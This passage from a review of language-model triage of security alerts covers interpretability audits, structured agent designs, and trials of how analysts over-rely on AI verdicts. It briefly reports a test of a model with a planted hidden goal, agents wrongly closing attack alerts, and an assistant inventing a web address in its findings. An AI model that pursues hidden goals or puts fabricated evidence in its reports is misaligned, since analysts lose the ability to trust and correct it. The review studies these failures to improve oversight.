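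Someone also has to interpret the output. Even after the software removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents software that groups related features automatically, but reports results for only two graphs about capital cities. An analyst who has minutes to decide on an alert can't do this work, and few SOCs employ a specialist to do it.

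Each graph also covers only one run. If an agent makes different searches in two runs, the two verdicts have different inputs and need separate graphs. The graph for a verdict treats the agent's earlier text as part of the input, so it may correctly trace "benign" to an empty search result without showing why the agent wrote a query that returned nothing. Explaining the query requires another graph, for the token where it went wrong.

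### Auditing a local model before deployment

These obstacles matter much less when a SOC audits a model it runs itself. The SOC can choose a few dozen alerts with known answers, spend several days on them, and bring in a specialist. Wrongly closed attacks are a good place to start. If a feature that responds to words like "update" is active in many of them, the SOC can give the files neutral names and count how many verdicts change. If many change, it can hide file names from the model or have a person review alerts with reassuring file names.

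An audit can also find faults in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the other language long before the model started writing in it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A SOC that trains a model on its own past tickets could make similar mistakes, for example by including the analyst's final verdict in the text of the alert.

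In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a model with a hidden goal. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause more often than agents that could not, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers were testing their own method on a model with a planted fault, so the result may not carry over to the accidental faults of a triage model.

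A SOC may not have to train these tools itself, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for several popular open models. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized Google model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, after an initial round of training. They report that the tools often still work after the target model is trained further, but they didn't study this carefully. So a SOC that fine-tunes the model after the audit should check the descriptions again on known alerts and repeat the tests that changed the verdicts.

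## Designing triage so that the verdict can be checked

Explaining a verdict after the fact is difficult with any of the methods so far. A SOC can make this easier by letting less of each verdict depend on a single generated answer. It might set the steps of the investigation in advance, have other models challenge the proposed verdict, compute the verdict with ordinary code, or limit which alerts the model may close. Researchers tested all four in 2026.

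### Fixing the steps of the investigation

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models 100 times each on the logs of an attack and of a quiet period, using a workflow with fixed steps. Software first runs a query that counts the events and lists the most frequent alerts and addresses. The model then chooses up to four prepared queries and some keywords to search for, and may write one query of its own. Software rejects any query that could change the data, runs the rest and saves the results. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third call takes the summary and returns "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or a request for one more round of searches.

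A verdict is easier to check when the last model call gets its evidence only from the summary. An analyst can then compare the summary with the saved query results and see whether the model invented or left out anything.

The table shows how often each model gave each verdict in 100 runs. The last column follows from these counts if the runs are independent.

| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Quiet logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Chance that two runs differ (attack, quiet) |
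|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 | 11%, 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 32%, 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 | 10%, 26% |

With the workflow, the models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, but they never recognised it when they received only the alert and the results of the opening query. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) attributes the difference "almost entirely to the structure" around the model. But without the workflow, the models never received the detailed log entries, so the comparison mostly shows that they needed those entries to recognise the attack. A fairer test would give the same model the same search tools without the fixed steps.

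The workflow also didn't make every model consistent. Without it, Gemma called both sets of logs benign in all 200 runs, so it was consistent but missed the attack every time. With it, Gemma usually recognised the attack, but two runs on the quiet logs would disagree half the time. GPT-5-mini was consistent, but so cautious that it would have sent every quiet case to an analyst.

### Why more reasoning didn't help

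Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts. Their comparison is fairer because every design had the same model and search tools. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM.

Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then answers. ReAct makes up to five, and each result guides the next search. Self-Consistency, the majority-vote design described earlier, runs ReAct three times. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own answer, and Chain-of-Verification has it write and answer checking questions before revising the verdict.

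Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and used about 5,000 tokens per alert. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and used 28,000 tokens per alert, and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% and used 33,000.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its verdict, the model had found no new records and only reinterpreted the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in the input.

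Empty searches were the most dangerous weakness. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. A search can come back empty even when there was an attack, for example if the agent looks for the attacker's address on the wrong machine or in a time window that ends a minute too early.

Treating an empty search result as a sign that an alert is harmless usually leads to the right verdict, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so the verdict was right 82% of the time. Some of those attacks may have been harder to find evidence for, so the empty searches may not have caused every error. Still, none of the designs checked whether an agent had searched widely enough before it closed an alert.

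The designs often missed different attacks. For 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), at least one of the five designs escalated the alert. A SOC that ran all five and escalated whenever any did would catch those 199, but would also escalate 143 harmless alerts and pay for five investigations per alert.

### A proposal, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, a system that divides an investigation among three language-model roles and a piece of ordinary software. AIDA records everything in a ledger that it can only add to, so a later step can't rewrite the evidence behind an earlier one.

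The model, acting as Strategist, requests searches, and the software, called the Executor, runs them. The Executor records whether each search returned data, found nothing or failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

Another call to the model, the Adversary, then receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. A third role, the Judge, reads both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches, with a maximum of three rounds. The Judge may dismiss an alert only if the evidence gives a harmless explanation or the search was complete enough to justify closing it, so an empty search alone is not sufficient.

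In one test case, an alert reports that the user rebecca.blake has logged in to a mail server from an address inside the company. The Strategist finds seven successful logins from that address within three minutes. It proposes to escalate, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins are too close together for a person and look scripted.

The Adversary objects that the ledger contains no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agrees and correctly dismisses the alert. An analyst can follow this dispute and check the seven logins, the addresses and the absence of failures against the ledger. Nobody has shown that a mail program made the connections, so that explanation remains a plausible guess.

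All 433 alerts of this type in the benchmark were harmless, so the benchmark can't show whether AIDA would notice a harmful one. An intruder who had stolen the password and was already inside the network could also log in repeatedly without a single failure.

### What AIDA's review adds

AIDA missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about $0.11 with GPT-4.1, so 20,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $2,200.

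The improvement in missed attacks did not come from the challenge or the Judge. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of them mistaken escalations of harmless alerts. The Strategist had proposed dismissing the seven missed attacks, and the review did not correct those mistakes. The Judge can order more searches, but it never did in this test because every investigation ended in the first round.

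In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system and used 6,737 tokens per alert instead of 36,988, but it raised more false alarms. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide made the results measurably worse, but removing only the Adversary made no significant difference. A SOC could reasonably start with a Strategist and a Judge and add the Adversary only if its own tests show a benefit.

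Part of the Strategist's success may come from being told in its instructions that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that for a scan the alert's own text is often the only sign of an attack. That advice is useful on this benchmark, where 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning. The study doesn't report results for Direct-Prompt with the same advice.

The mix of alerts is a bigger limitation. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A SOC that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, whereas AIDA missed seven and raised 12. Nobody could have devised that shortcut without knowing the answers, but because it works, the benchmark provides little evidence of how well AIDA can tell an attack from harmless activity when both trigger the same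 rule, which is the difficulty with the 02:10 alert.

AIDA also did well on 337 alerts from a second scenario with other kinds of attack, where it caught 19 of 20. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan, so it found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete evidence, so they couldn't correct the error and agreed with the dismissal.

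Tsegai and colleagues ran each investigation once, so AIDA's flip rate is unknown. They also did not test whether analysts make better decisions with the ledger.

Some of the ledger's benefits don't require several roles. For money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* requires a model to cite evidence in every paragraph and to list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. Software then checks the amounts, dates and order of events against the cited records. If a SOC applied this format to the 02:10 alert, a rationale that mentioned an approved rollout would have to cite the register entry. An agent without access to the register should list the entry as missing.

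### Letting fixed rules compute the verdict

AIDA's ledger preserves the evidence for a decision, but the decision is still generated text. An auditor has to rerun the Judge to reproduce it and may get a different answer. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) avoids this by having the model describe a program's behaviour and using a fixed formula to produce the verdict.

The model receives technical details extracted from a program file and returns a list of claims. It assigns each claim to one of 11 categories and gives it a severity from 1 to 5. Each category has a weight, such as 2.2 for suspicious system functions, 2.0 for signs that the program would survive a restart, and −1.5 for signs that it is harmless. The score is

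S = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

The multipliers for severities 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. For GLM-5.2, one of the six models tested, a score below 3.025 means "benign", and a score of 6.05 or more means "malicious". Anything in between is "suspicious". The lower threshold was chosen separately for each model using other files.

Suppose the model reports suspicious functions with severity 4, a way to survive a restart with severity 3, and a trusted signature with severity 3. The score is 2.75 + 2.00 − 1.50 = 3.25, so the verdict is "suspicious". An analyst who disagrees can see which claim to dispute. If the signature turns out to be forged, removing that claim raises the score to 4.75.

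The formula is deterministic, but its inputs can still vary between runs. In the same example, if a second run gives the restart claim a severity of 2 instead of 3, the claim contributes only 1.50, the total falls to 2.75, and the verdict becomes "benign".

Choi compared this method with asking each model directly for a verdict, using the same evidence from 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The direct verdict was more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. In a smaller test with ten runs on 59 programs, its median advantage was 11.9 to 17.8 points for the three models tested, and it was more accurate in every run.

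The formula could sharply reduce malware detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 99.3% of the malicious Windows programs when it gave the verdict itself, but only 57.7% when the formula computed the verdict from its claims. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers, the formula did worse than direct verdicts, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the loss. Different categories or a more complex formula might do better. One older model, whose direct verdicts flagged many harmless programs, was 16.3 points more accurate with the formula.

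The claims didn't make the results more stable either. The table shows how many of the 59 programs received the same decision, flagged or not flagged, in all ten runs.

| Model | Direct verdict | Verdict computed from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56 | 47 |

Old verdicts can be recomputed exactly from the stored claims. Choi reproduced all 9,456 saved verdicts this way, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. A SOC could also change the weights and see what verdicts the new formula would have given last year's files, without calling a model again. The results depend heavily on the scoring policy. When Choi switched to another version of it, only 49.5% of the labels stayed the same.

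Recomputing a verdict confirms only the arithmetic, and no expert checked whether the individual claims were true. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that the models understood what the programs do, because a simple classifier that used only the processor type and four basic file properties was slightly more accurate on the Windows programs than the direct verdicts were on average.

### Letting fixed rules run the investigation

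An agent can also go wrong before it reaches a verdict, by choosing poor searches or stopping at the wrong time. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a controller written in ordinary code to choose the searches and decide when to stop. The controller keeps a list of possible causes with a probability for each. After every search, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance of getting that result if the cause were true, then rescaling them so that they add up to one.

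The controller chooses the search that should reduce uncertainty most for the resources it uses. As an invented example, suppose the 02:10 alert is equally likely to be a rollout or an attack, which is one bit of uncertainty. The change register contains an entry for 95% of rollouts and, by coincidence, for 1% of attacks. Checking the register would remove about 0.82 bits on average. A reputation service that flags the download address in 30% of attacks and 10% of rollouts would remove only about 0.05 bits, so the controller would check the register first. If it found an entry, the probability of a rollout would rise from 50% to 99%.

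The controller can end the investigation when one cause has a probability of at least 0.8 and a current search result supports it. It accepts a verdict from the model only under the same conditions. A journal records each prediction before the search that tests it, and a program replays the journal afterwards to check every step.

Liu and Wang tested this with five downloadable models in 7,272 simulated investigations of alerts on a web service. When Qwen2.5-7B chose its own searches, it reached a correct and properly supported verdict in about one case in ten. It usually failed because it kept searching until its budget ran out. With the controller, it succeeded in every case in one study. Llama-3.1-8B never reached a verdict by itself, even when the controller's probability for one cause exceeded 0.999.

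The controller succeeded in 91.7% of cases without a language model. The best combinations of controller and model reached 100%, because the stronger models waited for direct evidence while the controller sometimes stopped after ruling out the alternatives. So the model added very little in this test, and most of the verdict can be recomputed from the journal.

That result depends on an unusually tidy environment that Liu and Wang designed. The possible causes are known in advance, and each search returns a ready-made label such as "exposed" instead of raw log entries. In a real SOC, something has to read the logs and choose the label, and a language model doing that could choose different labels for the same logs on different runs.

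Calculating the probabilities from the results of past investigations worked well in the simulation, but asking the models to estimate them reduced the success rate to between 7% and 38%. A SOC would probably have to use its own closed tickets, which contain few real attacks and some wrong verdicts. Liu and Wang looked for public data to test the controller more realistically, but found that three well-known datasets lack attacks that resemble routine administration and routine administration that resembles an attack.

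### Limiting which alerts the model may close

A SOC can let a model give the verdict but limit what that verdict can do. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale tested this in a simulated company with 26 types of attack. Detection software combined suspicious signals into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts analysts needed to see.

Without strict limits, the model removed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around three. But it also erased 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31% to 44%) that the earlier stages had detected, depending on which Gemini model was used. An attack counts as erased only if no alert about it remains, since analysts can still discover it through another alert.

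The restricted version uses a risk score that ordinary code calculates for each user, device or service. A new signal with weight w changes the existing risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

For example, a signal with a weight of 0.6 raises a risk of 0.5 to 0.8, and another with a weight of 0.5 then raises it to 0.9. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes straight to an analyst, and so does any alert with one of a few rare and severe signals. The model may close any other alert only if it returns "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

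On the first three simulated worlds, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks (61%). The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so only 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4, none of the 25 were missed, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model also closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but the attacks stayed visible because each had caused at least one other alert.

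Zero out of 25 is weak evidence of safety, since the true rate could have been as high as 11%. On three worlds created after the design was final, the model erased four of the 23 attacks left to it. The whole system kept 57% of the attacks, again with 5.8 false positives a day.

The policy accounts for only part of the improvement over the unrestricted filter. When Canale replayed saved answers without the limits on closing alerts, the model erased only four more attacks in the first three worlds. Improving the detection software that runs before the model made a much larger difference. In one world, the same Gemini model kept 37% of the attacks when it ran after the simpler detection software and 67% when it ran after the improved version.

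Some small models that Canale trained for this job gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 every time, so the confidence limit never stopped them. One of them erased 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk limit still worked because it didn't use anything the model wrote.

Rules for closing alerts cannot help with an attack that never triggers an alert. On the first three worlds, the system found 88% of attacks of the types its detection rules had been adjusted for, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

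### Accuracy, cost and what remains uncertain

The studies used different tasks and data, so the accuracy figures in this table can't rank the designs.

| Design | Accuracy | Cost | What a SOC can recompute | What still varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues | Correct in 93% of runs on attack logs and 57% on quiet logs | Less than $0.10 per run on commercial services | The query results, from the saved logs | The choice of queries, the summary and the verdict |
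| AIDA | Missed 3.1% of attack alerts | About $0.11 per alert | The searches, and whether cited entries exist | The proposal, the challenge and the Judge's decision |
| MARS | 3.7 to 20.9 points below direct verdicts | 0.96 to 1.41 times the cost of direct verdicts | The score and verdict, from the saved claims | The claims, their categories and their severities |
| HESP | 91.7% of cases without a language model, up to 100% with one | Half as much searching as Llama-3.1-8B's own choices | The probabilities, the order of searches and verdicts reached by the controller | When the model decides to finish, and how something reads raw logs |
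| Canale's policy | Kept 61% of attacks, then 57% on fresh worlds | About $1 a day in model calls for 200 simulated staff | Which alerts the model could close, and the outcome from its saved answers | The model's verdicts on the remaining alerts |

Only Choi directly measured the loss from making a verdict recomputable, by giving the same model the same evidence and changing how it reached the verdict. The loss was large enough that a SOC should not adopt this kind of formula for live triage just because it is easier to audit. Liu and Wang's results suggest that the loss can be avoided, but only when the evidence already comes as a few clear facts.

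A SOC could combine the two approaches by asking the model for a direct verdict and also scoring its claims with a formula. If either result pointed to an attack, the alert would go to an analyst. The SOC would close an alert without review only if neither did, and an auditor could recompute the score. The SOC would also still catch the attacks that only the direct verdict detects. However, analysts would receive more false alarms, and none of these studies tested the combination.

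For some alerts, the deciding facts are simple enough for code to check exactly. Code could keep the 02:10 alert open unless the change register contains an approved rollout for that laptop at that time and the downloaded file matches the approved installer. The model could still decode the command and find the register entry, and its rationale could vary from run to run, but closing the alert would depend on two facts that anyone can look up. This works only for activity the IT department records in advance. If an administrator starts an urgent repair at 02:10 and fills in the register the next morning, the alert has to go to an analyst.

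## Presenting verdicts and reasons to analysts

Analysts usually receive an alert with the model's verdict and rationale attached. These save time when the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict can lead an analyst to abandon a correct judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

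Thurner and colleagues asked SOC practitioners to rate five risks of using language models, and in almost every interview they rated over-reliance highest. The practitioners mainly feared missing real attacks. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. A few admitted they don't always check the output themselves.

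### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

The best evidence on how analysts respond to wrong verdicts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The agent, made by Microsoft, judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and had each of them classify 25 real emails as malicious or not.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group of 52 worked without the agent and received the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its rationales, and their emails were sorted so that those the agent had classified as malicious came first. The remaining 59 received their emails in the same sorted order but were given no indication that an AI was involved.

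The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the justification from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the justification for a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted miss and one planted false alarm. The analysts with the agent also learned that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time. Everyone could earn more by being fast and accurate, and correctly identifying an attack earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless email.

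With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as without it, and the average F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, as the product does, and that analysts review only the rest. They also depend on the agent having classified all the original emails correctly. Microsoft's internal measurements are closer to an agent that misses a fifth of the attacks and is wrong in a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts. With those error rates, analysts would find five times as many malicious emails per minute, and the F1 score would be 0.77.

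Most of the extra speed came from removing harmless emails from the queue. Bono used the group that didn't know about the agent to separate this effect from that of the verdicts and rationales, which accounted for only 17% of the improvement.

### What a false "not malicious" verdict did

The analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had called harmless, so Bono could measure how they responded to each kind of verdict.

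| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Correctly called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Correctly called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Planted false "malicious" | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Planted false "not malicious" | Wrongly called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as those working alone. Correct "not malicious" verdicts also had a significant effect, but a helpful one. "Malicious" verdicts, correct or false, made no significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts without checking, which is plausible because analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on each malicious email. But the margin of error for false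 alarms is about 19 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that they had a substantial effect too.

The result for missed attacks is also less precise than it appears from the percentages, because each analyst saw only one planted miss. The comparison is between 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52, a difference of 29 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17. The order of the emails may have contributed to the difference, because the planted miss always came after the first five emails for analysts with the agent but could come anywhere for those without it. The group that received the same order without any verdicts would have been the ideal comparison, but Bono does not report how many attacks it missed.

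The trial also can't show whether it was the verdict or the rationale that misled people, because the same group received both. The verdict was on the main screen and the rationale was in a separate file, which some analysts may never have opened. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

### Should analysts skip the benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that having analysts review emails the agent labels harmless has little benefit, because they will probably agree with the label. But analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, all of which automatic closing would have missed.

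Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. An agent that misses a fifth of the attacks, and is wrong in a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts, calls 880 emails harmless, including 24 attacks. The trial's percentages imply the following results for those 880 emails:

| What the SOC does with them | Attacks caught, out of 24 | False alarms | Share of all 120 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
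| Closes them automatically | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Has analysts review them with the verdict visible | 13 | 120 | 81% |
| Has analysts review them with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 87% |

The last row assumes that analysts who can't see the verdict would do as well as the group that worked without the agent.

Reviewing the benign verdicts therefore does catch attacks, and the argument for skipping them is that review takes too much time. Analysts would have to read 880 emails and deal with 120 false alarms to find 13 more attacks, and many SOCs don't have that time. In a Dropzone AI survey reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), on the news site ITPro, 55% of alerts were never investigated. Dropzone sells AI for SOCs and benefits from that finding, but if it is even roughly right, many of the alerts that are closed automatically would otherwise have had no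 review at all.

A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows a similar trade-off for alerts about possible intrusions. When simulated staff reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model closed benign alerts and isolated machines by itself, the system contained only 17 attacks, but the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and daily reviews fell from 76 to six. Real reviewers would make mistakes, so the simulation may overstate the benefit of human review.

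### Four ways to explain a recommendation

If analysts review a verdict, the form of the explanation may affect how well they judge it. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four forms of explanation in a simulated SIEM. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 alerts, four with each form of explanation, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

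| Explanation | Correct decisions | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| A written rationale of two or three sentences | 71% | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| A statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| A confidence bar with a rationale that users could open | 82% | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

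The confidence bar with an optional rationale did best, but its lead over the statement of what would change the recommendation was not statistically significant. Some novices accepted the written rationales uncritically. When shown only the confidence bar, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

The study doesn't show which explanation helps people catch a wrong recommendation, because Rajhans doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong. The score that the paper calls "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score means that people trusted the system more, which is desirable only if the system was trustworthy. The sample was small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

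The recommendations also came from a fixed template, so the study did not test explanations that vary between runs. This matters most for statements of what would change the recommendation, such as "if this address were not on a threat list, the alert would have a lower priority". A fixed rule can make such statements reliably true, but Kong and colleagues found that a language model's own suggestions are much less reliable. A SOC should therefore show a model's suggestion only after making the change and rerunning the model.

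### Linking confidence to the cost of a mistake

Even an accurate confidence score isn't enough for an analyst to decide whether to close an alert, because dismissing a real attack and investigating a false alarm do different amounts of harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing the score with a recommendation that takes this difference into account.

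Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of missing an attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a needless escalation. Escalating is at least as cheap as closing when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, analysts should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of being an attack. An alert labeled "benign, 85%" has a 15% chance of being an attack, so they should escalate it, even though the label looks like a reason to close it.

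Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on public network data, but they used fixed rules in place of analysts. With one of their two classifiers, a rule that escalated alerts at a probability of 70% or more missed 32,490 attacks, and a 50% rule missed 23,693. A 9% rule, which also used corrected probabilities, missed 2,286 but raised 20,396 false alarms, compared with 12,959 for the 50% rule. These results show the effect of a lower threshold but provide no evidence about how people respond to a display. The paper's study with 25 students and 15 practitioners is so far only a protocol.

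The proposal's safety rule for uncertain alerts escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%. The rule had no effect in this test because all such alerts were already above the 9% threshold. The threshold also depends on p being accurate, and the confidence scores that language models write are often very inaccurate.

### What analysts do with an assistant at work

Studies inside working SOCs show how analysts use an assistant on real alerts, but without planted errors they cannot measure how many wrong verdicts analysts accept. In the most detailed study, at a university, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. They then studied 108 tickets on which six experienced analysts had chosen to use it.

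In the first four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three tickets. Its findings were correct, but they were in text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, as the analysts already did in their own reports. In the last four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on nearly half of all tickets. The text-only model couldn't have produced the images, so analysts could see that a result came from the original source. Other changes, including a new report layout, may also have contributed to the increase.

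Analysts may not check evidence even when it is easy to check. The analysts lowered eight of the assistant's 30 "malicious" verdicts but changed none of its 38 "benign" ones. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The analysts' willingness to question "malicious" verdicts but not "benign" ones resembles the result of the Microsoft trial.

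Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that analysts corrected the assistant's verdicts and caught at least one fabrication. The assistant had named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many other errors the analysts missed. One analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end of the study.

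Practitioners elsewhere complain about having to check model output. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Comments about reliability were mostly negative. Four posts specifically criticised the unpredictability of the output, and ten described the extra work of verifying or correcting it. One practitioner reported spending nearly four times as much effort on correcting the model as on the incidents. Only five posts described leaving a whole class of tasks to a model. The posters were anonymous and chose to comment, so these counts don't measure how common the problems are.

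Adoption has continued despite these complaints. In the Dropzone survey, 39% of respondents said they used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response.

### Showing the evidence before the verdict

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which having people decide before they saw the advice reduced over-reliance. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that a link to the change-register entry would help an analyst more than a well-written paragraph about an approved rollout, even if the paragraph is faithful.

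For the 02:10 alert, the screen could first show the decoded command, the register entry and the download address. The analyst would then record a provisional decision before seeing the model's verdict. If the two differed, the analyst would have to explain the final choice.

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't always stop people from adopting its mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. This corrected 29 mistakes but turned 38 right answers (7% of all assessments) into wrong ones. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the 46% in Microsoft's trial,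 because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

This method also takes time, so a SOC might use it only where a wrongly closed alert would do the most damage. It can't help if the agent never collected the deciding evidence.

### Stating what the model did not see

A benign verdict often depends on things the model didn't find. Bono reproduces a rationale in which the agent judges a newsletter harmless partly because the analysis found "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". The screen should therefore show which searches the agent ran and whether they worked, in a record like the ledger in Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA.

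Analysts need to know how to use a tool properly and what data it can access. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe six months of building language-model tools inside a company's SOC, where analysts at first understood neither. The researchers changed the interface and let analysts add their own information. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use.

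Sometimes only the analysts have the missing information. The university assistant labelled 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on this network often use the service, but the assistant had no way to look that up. If the screen had shown what information was missing, an analyst could have supplied it once for all 15 alerts.

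The assistant may also have access to the right record without examining it. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes the university team's earlier test on eight tickets, presented at a February 2026 workshop. The assistant reported a database attack because a detection rule had matched and a reputation service had flagged the sender. The analyst, who had helped build the tool, then asked it to check the traffic. The traffic was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. A line reading "network traffic not examined" would have pointed any analyst to the same check.

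The 02:10 alert should show the equivalent line, "change register not connected", next to the verdict, where an analyst in a hurry will see it. Rajhans recommends similar warnings about a model's blind spots, but none of these studies measured whether such warnings change analysts' decisions.

### Showing that runs disagree

No published experiment appears to have shown SOC analysts that repeated runs of a model disagreed and then measured what the analysts did next. The closest is *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), in which ordinary users saw ten responses to the same prompt and compared them. One participant said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also thought that varied answers showed the model could give good information. Another considered the model reliable because its ten responses were similar.

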